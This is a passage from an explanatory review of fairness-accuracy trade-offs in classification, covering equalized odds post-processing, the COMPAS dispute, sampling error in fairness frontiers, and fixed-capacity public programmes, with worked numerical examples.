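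When the group and the feature disagree, the group is more often right, so the most accurate classifier predicts from the group alone and is right 95% of the time. It approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0, which gives a violation of 1. Because its decisions don't distinguish positives from negatives within a group, post-processing can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Predicting from the feature alone would satisfy equalized odds exactly with 90% accuracy, so 40 of the 45 points lost are due to post-processing.

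However, this example only works if the developer has thrown the score away. The true probabilities of being positive are:

| | Feature is 1 | Feature is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 32.1% | 0.6% |

A threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 approves exactly the people whose feature is 1. Separate thresholds on this score therefore recover the 90% solution, as Hardt and colleagues' result on the ideal score implies.

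In a second example from Woodworth and colleagues, keeping the score doesn't help. The developer can only train a very simple model, such as a linear one with a tight limit on how many features it uses. The model uses the group and ignores the feature, so thresholds on its score can't recover the feature's information. To make the model use the feature instead, the developer would have to impose the fairness constraint during training. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers should do this in general, then correct any remaining violation.

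Cruz and Hardt accept that such cases exist, but found none among their 11,000 models. They suggest that gradient boosting on large tables produces scores close to the ideal one, so thresholds are close to optimal too. This is plausible, since all five winning models used gradient boosting. If it is right, the result may fail where models are weaker, and Cruz and Hardt raise that possibility for smaller datasets such as the medical survey.

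Research from 2026 doesn't settle the matter for equalized odds. Wilms and Heitz prove that group-specific thresholds are optimal among all possible decision rules, which supports the census result, but their theorem covers only criteria that compare one rate at a time. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, report the opposite pattern. A network they trained to produce features suited to later threshold adjustments consistently gave better trade-offs than thresholds on an ordinary network. They measured demographic parity, though, so their result only suggests that better scores may exist for equalized odds. On ACSIncome, *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) requires demographic parity as well as equal error rates.

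### Decisions made without knowing the group

Separate thresholds require the decision maker to know each person's group and treat groups differently, which is often illegal or impractical. Hou and Zhang mention the US Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions. A developer may still have group labels in old records and can use them for training, but the finished classifier has to work without them.

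The loss can be much larger in that case. Return to the two equal groups for which a classifier is right 90% and 70% of the time, and suppose the developer has only its yes-or-no decisions. When the group is known, the developer can add noise to A's decisions alone. Without it, any noise affects both groups. If the developer approves a share p of the people the classifier accepted and a share q of those it rejected, then

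violation = 0.2 × (p − q)

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.3 × (p − q)

Exact equality requires p = q, which is a lottery that ignores the classifier.

| Violation allowed | Group known | Group unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| 0 | 70% | 50% |

Real data usually contain other features that partly indicate the group, and the best rule uses them. Zeng and colleagues derived optimal rules for this situation, as did Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*. The idea is to compare each approval's effect on accuracy with its effect on the gaps between groups.

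Let p be the probability that a person with features x is positive. Approving them instead of refusing them changes expected accuracy by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Write P(a, 1 | x) for the probability that they are both in group a and positive, and P(a, 1) for the share of such people in the whole population. The rule of Chen and colleagues amounts to approving the person if

2p − 1 > λ₁ × [P(a, 1 | x)/P(a, 1) − P(b, 1 | x)/P(b, 1)] + λ₀ × [P(a, 0 | x)/P(a, 0) − P(b, 0 | x)/P(b, 0)]

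The first bracket is the approval's effect on the TPR gap, and the second is its effect on the FPR gap. The developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₀ so that both gaps stay within the tolerance. If both weights are zero, the rule approves everyone with p above one half. If the group is known, each side of the inequality is linear in p, so the rule reduces to one threshold per group, as Zeng and colleagues also found.

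Suppose positives in group a are approved too often, λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₀ = 0, and all four combinations of group and label are equally common. The table shows four invented applicants. Its third column gives the probability that the applicant belongs to group a if they are in fact positive.

| Applicant | p | Chance of group a, if positive | 2p − 1 | Right-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
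| 1 | 60% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.24 | Refuse |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.00 | Approve |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 0.80 | 0.36 | Approve |
| 4 | 45% | 25% | −0.10 | −0.18 | Approve |

The first two applicants are equally likely to be positive, but the first is refused for resembling group a. The rule never uses recorded group membership, but it estimates each person's group from other features and treats them accordingly. A developer can also produce such a rule by accident. In an example from Wilms and Heitz, a method that builds fairness into training arrived at group-specific thresholds without access to the group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives rules of the same kind for several protected attributes at once, shifting each person's threshold by a weighted sum of their group probabilities.

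Tightening the tolerance can restore decisions that a looser tolerance reversed. In a simulation of 1,200 people, Chen and colleagues found that some decisions the rule reversed at a tolerance of 0.15 went back to their original value at 0.01. The two gaps interact, so there is no fixed order in which to correct people's decisions.

The accuracy loss depends on how well the developer can predict the group. If the features of a person with a positive label make group a 55% likely and group b 45% likely, approving them changes the TPR gap only a tenth as much as it would if their group were certain. Hou and Zhang prove, for equal opportunity, that errors in predicting the group add to the unavoidable loss, and that a very strict constraint can leave the classifier with no useful accuracy.

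*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* reports similar results on ACSIncome and three other datasets. Models that used group membership were generally more accurate before any correction, and post-processing usually brought them to a lower fairness violation. When models didn't use group membership, methods that build fairness into training were sometimes more accurate than post-processing, although most couldn't reach equally low violations. The census finding therefore applies most clearly when the decision maker is allowed to use group membership.

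Chen and colleagues also tested their rule on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They predicted three labels and equalized error rates by sex or by age, without using either attribute at decision time. Each cell gives accuracy, with the violation on test data in brackets, both in percent.

| Label and protected attribute | No constraint | Target 5% | Target 1% | Thresholds using the group |
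|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, sex | 81.9 (23.8) | 80.1 (2.2) | 79.3 (4.0) | 71.7 (3.8) |
| Attractive, age | 82.0 (24.7) | 78.2 (6.6) | 76.9 (2.0) | 71.4 (3.4) |
| Big nose, sex | 84.1 (44.9) | 83.3 (4.3) | 83.2 (1.7) | 78.2 (0.5) |
| Big nose, age | 84.5 (21.0) | 84.2 (4.1) | 83.6 (2.4) | 80.1 (1.3) |
| Bags under eyes, sex | 85.2 (19.0) | 84.7 (5.6) | 83.1 (1.7) | 80.2 (1.7) |
| Bags under eyes, age | 85.6 (13.7) | 85.1 (5.4) | 83.6 (1.8) | 81.7 (1.6) |

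At the 5% target, the accuracy loss was under 1 point in four of the six tasks and 3.8 points in the worst. A large initial violation didn't predict a large loss. For "big nose" and sex, the violation fell from 44.9% to 4.3% and accuracy dropped by 0.8 points.

The results in the last column, which uses the method of Hardt and colleagues, look surprisingly bad. Access to the group can't make the best possible rule worse, because the rule doesn't have to use it. The likely explanation is one of the errors that Cruz and Hardt warn about. The method is designed to produce exact equality, and some software versions adjust finished yes-or-no decisions without using the score.

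The rule works less well when there is little data, because it needs reliable estimates of each person's group and label together. Chen and colleagues blame poor estimates for its weaker results on COMPAS, where they had only 5,278 defendants.

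## Recidivism prediction: a small dataset with uncertain gaps

The COMPAS data cover only a few thousand defendants, too few to measure small gaps in error rates with any confidence. COMPAS may still be the dataset fairness researchers use most, and the argument about unequal error rates became public through it.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe, now called Equivant, built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help courts judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), courts have used it in several US states, including Florida, New York, Wisconsin and California. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

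In 2016, ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for their later arrests. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) recounts that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had such a score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. The violation of equalized odds, taken as the larger of the two gaps, was therefore 0.22.

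Northpointe answered that a given score meant the same thing for both groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) confirmed from ProPublica's data that the scores were calibrated in this sense. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 60% of white people and 61% of Black people reoffended.

Both sides had their numbers right. The two findings can coexist because precision, the share of flagged people who really are positive, depends on the base rate π:

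precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the group with the lower base rate has the lower precision. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved versions of the general result that a score can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

### Flaws in the data

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the file that most researchers use. ProPublica had arrest records up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if COMPAS had scored them by 1 April 2014. It dropped people scored later who had not reoffended but kept the 998 who had. Removing those 998 people shrinks the file from 7,214 to 6,216 defendants and lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

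The mistake has no effect on the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found little effect on the false negative rate or accuracy. But it does change the largest possible accuracy cost of equalized odds. Predicting that nobody will reoffend is right 55% of the time in ProPublica's file and 64% of the time in the corrected one, so for a model that is 68% accurate on both, that maximum falls from 13 percentage points to 4.

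Other problems are harder to fix. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists several that Bao and colleagues had raised: there is no reliable record of who actually reoffended, the recorded features carry racial bias, and outcomes are available only for a selected set of people. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the file does not clearly show whether a defendant was in jail before trial. It also repeats 2021 advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* still used COMPAS, but only for technical comparison with earlier work.

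### The cost of equal false positive rates in crimes

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured how fairness constraints affect violent crime rather than accuracy. They used 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Broward County data and counted defendants as positive if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. Their own logistic regression, which did not use race as an input, ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 against 0.73.

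Every rule they compared had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They chose the thresholds on 70% of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits.

The rule that prevented the most violent crime used a single threshold. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equalizing these false positive rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. Of the people detained under the equalized rule, 14% were low risk, meaning the single threshold would have released them. Per 1,000 defendants, 42 lower-risk people were detained and 42 higher-risk people were released. Equalizing detention rates instead would have raised violent crime by 9%.

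A 7% rise in crime may correspond to only a small loss of accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the people released under the single threshold commit a violent crime, or 70 per 1,000 defendants. A 7% rise is about five more crimes. Because the number of detainees is fixed, about five more people who would not have committed a violent crime are also jailed. These ten or so extra errors lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

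The estimate covers only half of equalized odds. Requiring equal true positive rates as well, with the same 30% detained, could raise the number of crimes further but could not lower it. The estimate is also uncertain because each test split had only about 1,000 people and the 100 splits all reused the same 3,377. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also describe selecting defendants by the rule Barenstein later criticised, so their sample probably contains too many violent reoffenders.

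### The objection to equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to equalized odds itself. They prove that a court weighing crimes prevented against the burden of detention does best by detaining everyone above a single risk threshold, whatever their race. Equal false positive rates generally require a separate threshold for each race. A Black defendant could then go free while an equally risky white defendant goes to jail. US courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test, to separate thresholds.

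They also argue that false positive rates are a poor guide to how strictly a court treats each group. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is at least 40%. Group A has 400 people at 50% risk and 600 at 10%, while group B has 100 at 50% and 900 at 10%. The court applies the same threshold to both groups, yet it detains 27% of the people in A who would not reoffend and only 6% of those in B. The rates differ because more of A's members are above the threshold. Economists call this infra-marginality. It can arise even when the groups have the same average risk, if one group has more people at very high risk.

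Defenders of equal error rates can reply that a shared threshold is unfair if the scores behind it are unfair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a good example themselves. In each of two groups, 20% of people would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a score above 30%. The scoring tool sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the court detains only Black defendants. If a fifth of Black defendants are in the top band, the court detains 15% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend and none of the white defendants who would not. Comparing these false positive rates reveals discrimination that a calibration check misses.

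But nobody can tell from the error rates alone whether a gap reflects real differences in risk or a tool that ignores information about one group, just as nobody can tell Hardt and colleagues' two situations apart. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that auditors need to inspect the algorithm as well as its decisions.

Another reply is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, Black people may be arrested more often than white people for the same behaviour, and the scores will understate the risk that white defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime, because the racial mix of people arrested for it matches the mix of offenders that victims report. The reply is stronger for the usual COMPAS label, which includes minor offences.

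Legal scholars also disagree about what standard sentencing algorithms should meet. *Reprogramming Fairness*, a law review article, proposes equalized odds, modeled on affirmative action in higher education. The Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions weakens that analogy. Huq (2019), a co-author of the 2017 study, argues that courts should judge these algorithms by their long-term effect on racial stratification. Neither the rise in crime nor the gap in error rates measures that effect.

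To reduce wrongful detention without separate thresholds, Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting more data, raising the threshold for everyone, and supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

### Equalized odds combined with other criteria

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), Kevin Jiang and Edgar Dobriban tested what happens when a developer asks for both equal error rates, which ProPublica wanted, and equal precision, which Northpointe defended. They used data on 5,278 Black and white defendants from COMPAS and 1.66 million people in five racial groups from ACSIncome.

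For each dataset, they trained a small neural network on 30% of the data, with race as an input. They fitted the fairness methods on another 35% and tested them on the remaining 35%, then repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds. The tolerance was 0.05 for every criterion.

They used the method from *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* to impose equalized odds alone or equal selection rates alone. They built their own method to impose all the criteria together. Like Cruz and Hardt's, it uses a linear programme to search the groups' ROC hulls. A limit on the precision gap isn't linear in the TPR and FPR, because precision is a ratio, but it becomes linear if the developer fixes a target precision and requires every group to be near it. The method tries 1,000 targets and keeps the most accurate solution.

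The table shows average results on test data.

| Data and criteria | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | Selection gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 68% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, equalized odds | 67% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| COMPAS, equal selection | 67% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, all of them | 61% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| ACSIncome, none | 79% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
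| ACSIncome, equalized odds | 78% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| ACSIncome, equal selection | 78% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| ACSIncome, all of them | 69% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Equalized odds alone lowered accuracy by about one point on each dataset, but on COMPAS the method missed its target, leaving an average TPR gap of 0.09. The gap was just as large on the data used for fitting, so chance variation in the test samples doesn't explain it. The method adjusts the network's risk estimates, which may be less reliable for one of the groups.

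The equal-selection row gives a better estimate for COMPAS. That rule was not designed to equalize odds, but its TPR and FPR gaps averaged only 0.04 and 0.03, and its accuracy was also 67%. Getting close to equalized odds on COMPAS therefore seems to lower accuracy by only one or two points. This is consistent with the ceiling for COMPAS, which did not rule out zero loss.

The same row shows that equalizing precision causes most of the drop in accuracy to 61%. A rule with nearly equal selection rates and error rates still had 67% accuracy, but its precision gap was 0.15. Reducing that gap to 0.07 lowered accuracy by another six points. On ACSIncome, accuracy fell from 78% to 69% as the precision gap fell from more than 0.30 to 0.07.

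An invented example shows why requiring equal precision reduces accuracy so much. Two groups of equal size have base rates of 50% and 35%, and both have a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.3. Overall accuracy is 66%. The selection rates, 45% and 40.5%, are within 0.05 of each other, but precision is 67% in the first group and 52% in the second.

If the second group's predictions can't improve, the developer has to make the first group's worse. The full tolerance allows the first group a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.35, but its precision is then 61%, still 9 points too high. A tolerance of 0.05 has more effect when the rates are small. With TPRs of 0.12 and 0.08 and FPRs of 0.05 and 0.02 for the first and second groups, precision is 71% and 68%, and the classifier meets all the criteria. But it misses about nine in ten positives, and its overall accuracy is 60%.

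A better method of fitting would not have helped much. Even when Jiang and Dobriban calculated the best rates using the test data, which no developer could do in practice, accuracy was only 62% on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome. Dividing ACSIncome by sex instead of race made more difference, and accuracy under all the criteria was then 75%.

Another experiment required equal TPRs, equal precision and equal false omission rates, with a looser tolerance of 0.10. The false omission rate is the share of people marked negative whose true label is positive. Accuracy on ACSIncome with five racial groups fell from 78% to 57%, which is worse than the 63% from predicting "no" for everyone. That constant prediction limits the loss under equalized odds, but it fails these constraints because its false omission rate in each group equals the group's base rate, and the base rates differ too much to meet the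 tolerance. Requiring only equal TPRs, at the same tolerance, left accuracy at 79%.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Northpointe's defence can also be read as a claim that its scores are calibrated, which is a weaker condition than equal precision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows that calibrated scores and equalized odds are often compatible. The impossibility results apply when the same output has to satisfy both conditions, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar require the score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decision based on it to have equal error rates.

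They prove that a decision rule can come from a calibrated score with a shared cutoff c if, in every group, the fraction of people who are actually positive is at least c among those marked positive and less than c among those marked negative. Precision can differ between groups, as long as it is at least c in each.

The previous example meets this condition at a cutoff of 50%. Both groups have a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3. The developer gives each person the actual share of positives among people in the same group with the same decision:

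| | Marked positive | Marked negative |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate 50% | 67% | 36% |
| Base rate 35% | 52% | 24% |

These scores are calibrated, and a court that detains everyone above 50% satisfies equalized odds exactly. If the second group's base rate were 30%, the precision among its detained members would be 46%. A calibrated score would then put those people below the cutoff, and the court's rule would no longer satisfy equalized odds. Better features make this failure less likely because they raise the ROC curves and allow higher precision.

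Two scores per group would discard a lot of useful information. Reich and Vijaykumar therefore use a linear programme to find the calibrated scores that stay closest to the original ones while producing the chosen error rates. On COMPAS, the method removed the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated.

In their lending example, they used a US household survey to predict who would be able to pay for housing and utilities, and equalized TPRs between people with more and less education. This raised the lender's loss by 3%, from 0.517 to 0.532. Also requiring calibration did not raise it further. Leaving sensitive features out of the model, a common alternative, raised the loss to 0.591.

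The method does not remove the accuracy cost of equalized odds, because the decisions still have to change. It also only partly answers the objection about separate thresholds. The court uses one cutoff for everyone, but the developer has altered the scores differently for each race, partly at random.

### How sampling error blurs the end of the curve

All of these COMPAS results depend on small test sets. A 35% split of 5,278 defendants is about 1,850 people, and roughly 300 of them are white defendants who reoffended. The 95% interval for the gap between two groups' TPRs is approximately

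measured gap ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

where p is the TPR and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive cases in the two groups. With a TPR of 0.7 and 300 positives in each group, the interval is ±0.07. A measured gap of 0.05 could then be a true gap of zero or of 0.12. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 takes about 16,000 positives in each group. ProPublica's whole file has about 3,250 people who reoffended within two years.

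Sampling error also inflates the measured violation when the true violation is zero. Two groups with the same true TPR will still have slightly different measured TPRs by chance. The violation is the largest of several absolute differences, so these chance gaps can't cancel out, and the gap most inflated by chance sets its value.

The table shows the effect when every group has a true TPR of 0.7 and a true FPR of 0.3, with as many negatives as positives.

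| Positives per group | 95% interval for one TPR gap | Average measured violation, two groups | Average measured violation, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | ±0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 16,000 | ±0.01 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Averaging over 50 random seeds doesn't fix this. Each seed's violation can't be negative, so violations produced by chance don't cancel out. The gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 in Jiang and Dobriban's COMPAS results are about what chance alone could produce.

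A measured frontier for COMPAS therefore tends to stop at a violation of a few hundredths, even if some of the classifiers on it satisfy equalized odds exactly. Accuracy often falls fastest near zero violation. Accuracy estimates are also uncertain, by about ±2 points for one test set of this size. Researchers can measure the difference in accuracy between two classifiers more precisely by testing both on the same people, because the classifiers share many errors.

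Choosing among models can bias the result in the other direction. If a researcher tests many models and picks the one with the smallest measured violation, that model probably looks fairer than it is. Measuring its violation again on fresh test data would correct this.

### Error bands for the frontier

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, demonstrate the problem on COMPAS. They tested the same trained model on two samples and got different curves, one of which looked clearly worse for accuracies between 62% and 66%.

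Their remedy is a confidence band around the frontier. It covers yes-or-no classification and three fairness measures: demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. They define the frontier as the smallest fairness violation possible at each level of accuracy.

Researchers usually trace a frontier by training dozens of networks, each with a different penalty for unfairness. Taufiq and colleagues train one network that takes the size of the penalty as an input, so they can move along the curve without retraining. They then measure its accuracy and fairness violation on separate data and calculate a confidence interval for each. Their simplest interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, would be ±5 percentage points for accuracy measured on 721 people, a tenth of ProPublica's file. They also use narrower intervals, some of them only approximately valid in small samples.

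The upper edge of the band is more reliable than the lower edge. If a real model very probably has at least 65% accuracy and a violation of at most 0.10, then the smallest possible violation at 65% accuracy is very probably no more than 0.10. This holds even if the model is poor. The lower edge must account for better models that nobody has trained. To estimate how much lower it should be, Taufiq and colleagues train two more networks in the ordinary way and lower the edge if either one beats the first. The lower edge therefore depends partly on a judgement about how good the networks are.

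They tested the bands on COMPAS, Adult, CelebA and the text dataset Jigsaw. Across the four datasets and three fairness measures, 45% of the results from an adversarial training method were above the band, so sampling error was unlikely to explain them. For separately trained networks with a simple fairness penalty, the figure was 2%. Almost no results from any method were below the band. Near-zero fairness violations seemed much harder to reach on COMPAS than on Jigsaw.

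*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025; revised October 2026) studies a different task, predicting a number by linear regression with one model for two groups. It measures error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and unfairness as the gap between the groups' average errors, so its bounds don't apply to equalized odds. An extension to logistic regression shows similar effects, but it also compares average prediction losses rather than TPRs or FPRs.

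They bound the distance between the estimated and true results along the whole frontier. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. They also find that estimation error can affect the groups unevenly. Even when the overall loss is small, one group's predictions can get worse while the other's improve, so the resulting model may favour a group the developer did not intend to favour.

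Fallah and colleagues also work out which group to collect more data on. If the developer already knows how the features are distributed in each group, the answer depends on each group's weight in the objective and how variable its data are. They recommend samples of similar size if the developer doesn't know these distributions and the features predict the outcome very differently in the two groups.

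## Public programmes with limited places: almost no measured cost

In the study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, every rule had to detain the same 30% of defendants. Programmes that offer help have a similar limit, because a county can afford a limited number of outreach calls and a city a limited number of inspections. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four such cases in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Equalizing recall (the true positive rate) changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of them. However, equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which could lower precision much more.

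### Four programmes

Three of the cases come from the researchers' own work with governments. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to people likely to return to jail within a year. San Jose, California, wanted to find serious safety violations in apartment blocks and other shared housing, but had too few staff to inspect all 4,500 properties every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support students likely to drop out. The study covers the state of San Salvador, with about 300,000 students a year.

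The fourth case uses public data from DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers request money for classroom supplies. The researchers imagined a programme that would help requests likely to miss their funding goal.

| Programme | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | 500 | 12% | White and non-white people |
| San Jose | 500 | 43% | Housing in areas with median incomes above and below $55,000 |
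| El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
| DonorsChoose | 1,000 | 24% | High-poverty schools and others |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured performance by precision, the share of places that go to true positives. With the number of places fixed, precision also determines recall and accuracy. They chose recall as the fairness measure because these programmes offer help, so missing someone in need matters more than helping someone who would have managed without it.

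### Equalizing recall when the number of places is fixed

The developer ranks each group's members by score and notes beside each person the recall so far, meaning the share of the group's positives found up to that point. The developer then merges the lists in order of recall, lowest first, and fills the places from the top. Because recall never falls further down a list, each number of places has only one solution, apart from ties.

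Suppose a programme has 100 places. In group A, 40 people have a 70% risk and 40 have a 60% risk. In group B, 10 people have a 70% risk, 10 have a 60% risk and 10 have a 50% risk. Everyone else has a risk of 50% or less. A single threshold of 60% for both groups fills the places exactly.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true positives | 230 | 90 | 320 |
| Places with one threshold | 80 | 20 | 100 |
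| True positives reached | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Recall | 22.6% | 14.4% | 20.3% |
| Places with equal recall | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| True positives reached | 46 | 18 | 64 |
| Recall | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At first, recall is 57% higher in A than in B. Moving ten places from A to B removes the disparity and lowers precision from 65% to 64%.

The developer can calculate recall only after the outcomes are known, so the split of places between groups has to come from past data. Rodolfa and colleagues trained models on one period and used the next to choose a model and set the split. They then retrained the model and tested the same split on a third period, repeating the process for five to ten test periods in each setting. Carrying forward the number of places for each group, instead of each group's score threshold, keeps the total fixed even if scores drift.

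### What the tests found

Before any correction, recall in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people. The largest disparity, in El Salvador, was 250%. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) reports disparities of 30% to 100% for ordinary models in the same four settings, so the starting disparities are uncertain.

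Separate thresholds greatly reduced the disparities. The differences in precision were not statistically significant (p = 0.47 in San Jose, 0.71 in El Salvador, 0.83 for DonorsChoose and 0.84 in Johnson County). In an initial test on one period in Johnson County, the researchers corrected every model they had trained. Precision changed by an average of −0.0006, or 0.3 people out of 500, with a standard deviation of 0.0087.

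In later Johnson County tests, the uncorrected models' recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the correction made recall nearly equal for the two groups. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied more. Precision was almost the same with and without the correction for every number of places the researchers tried.

Other methods did much worse. Lamba and colleagues found that removing the protected attribute or resampling the training data helped only in some settings. Choosing a fairer model from the existing set, without adjusting its thresholds, removed the disparity for DonorsChoose but lost nearly half the precision. In Johnson County, it lost a lot of precision and still left a recall ratio of 1.27. A method that equalized false negative rates during training also failed, probably because it did so at the model's default cutoff, while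 the programme used a much stricter one.

### Why swapping places costs so little

With a fixed number of places, the loss has a simple formula:

loss of precision = share of places that change hands × (average risk of those who lose a place − average risk of those who gain one)

In the invented example, 10% of places go to different people, whose average risk is 10 points lower than that of the people they replace, so precision falls by 1 point. The first reductions in the equalized odds violation lower precision very little because, at a shared threshold, the last person selected in one group and the first person passed over in the other have nearly the same risk.

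When many more people need help than the programme can serve, their risks stay similar further down the ranking. In San Salvador, a 25% dropout rate means that about 75,000 students will drop out, but the programme has only 10,000 places, so many students just below the cutoff are likely to drop out too.

When places are scarce, a disparity can also be large as a ratio but small in percentage points. Even perfect selection in San Salvador would reach only 13% of future dropouts, and a model with twice the precision of random selection reaches about 7%. In the invented example, the 57% disparity is a gap of 8 percentage points.

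As in the training scheme described earlier, the loss is much smaller when measured as overall accuracy. A one-point drop in precision in San Salvador is equivalent to a drop of only 0.07 points in accuracy over all 300,000 students.

Rodolfa and colleagues suspected that the loss would grow if programmes had more places, since they would then select people further down the list, where positives are rarer. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) equalized recall on six standard datasets while selecting anywhere from 1% to 100% of people. On four of the datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, the loss of precision was instead highest when they selected few people. One likely reason is that the top of a ranking can come almost entirely from one group, so equalizing recall moves a large share of the few places to another group.

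Averaged over all those selection rates, the loss was still small, between 0 and 1.4 points. Goethals and colleagues agree that the loss can be negligible when places are very scarce, but only if the model is good enough and the base rate is much higher than the share selected. San Salvador meets the second condition easily, with a base rate of 25% and places for about 3% of students.

### When equal recall becomes expensive

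The loss can be very large if the model can identify high-risk people in one group but not in the other. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people and 100 positives, and the programme has 20 places. In group A, the model identifies 20 people with a 90% risk. In group B, it has no useful information and gives everyone a 10% risk. Giving all the places to A reaches 18 positives on average. To equalize recall, the programme must give 2 places to A and 18 to B, which reaches an average of 1.8 positives in each group. Precision falls from 90% to 18%.

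Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that when base rates are equal and the model identifies more high-risk people in one group, equal recall gives the other group places at an equal or higher rate. In extreme cases, nearly all the places go to people for whom the model has almost no information.

They propose comparing the positives reached in each group with the number the programme could reach by giving that group every place. In the example, those maximums are 18 for A and 2 for B. Giving each group ten places would reach half of each maximum, or 10 positives in total. With two groups, this rule always keeps at least half of the true positives that an unconstrained programme would reach.

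Rodolfa and colleagues also expected larger losses where the features predict the outcome much less accurately for one group than for others. Their four settings suggest that such extreme differences don't occur everywhere, but four cases are too few to show how common they are.

### How large a loss the tests could have missed

A p-value of 0.84 means that the measured difference between two precisions is small compared with the variation in the data, which could itself be large, so it does not show that the precisions are equal. A better test would set a margin, such as 2 points, and check whether the data rule out a larger loss.

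Rodolfa and colleagues report only that each difference was at most 1 point, but the p-values can be used to estimate roughly how large the true losses could be. For Johnson County, with ten test periods and a p-value of 0.84, the 95% interval extends about ten times the measured difference on each side. A measured loss of 0.2 points in precision would therefore be consistent with a true loss of a little over 2 points, and a measured loss of 0.5 points with a true loss of more than 5. For San Jose, the interval extends about three times the measured difference on each side, so a measured loss of 1 point would be consistent with a true loss of 4 points.

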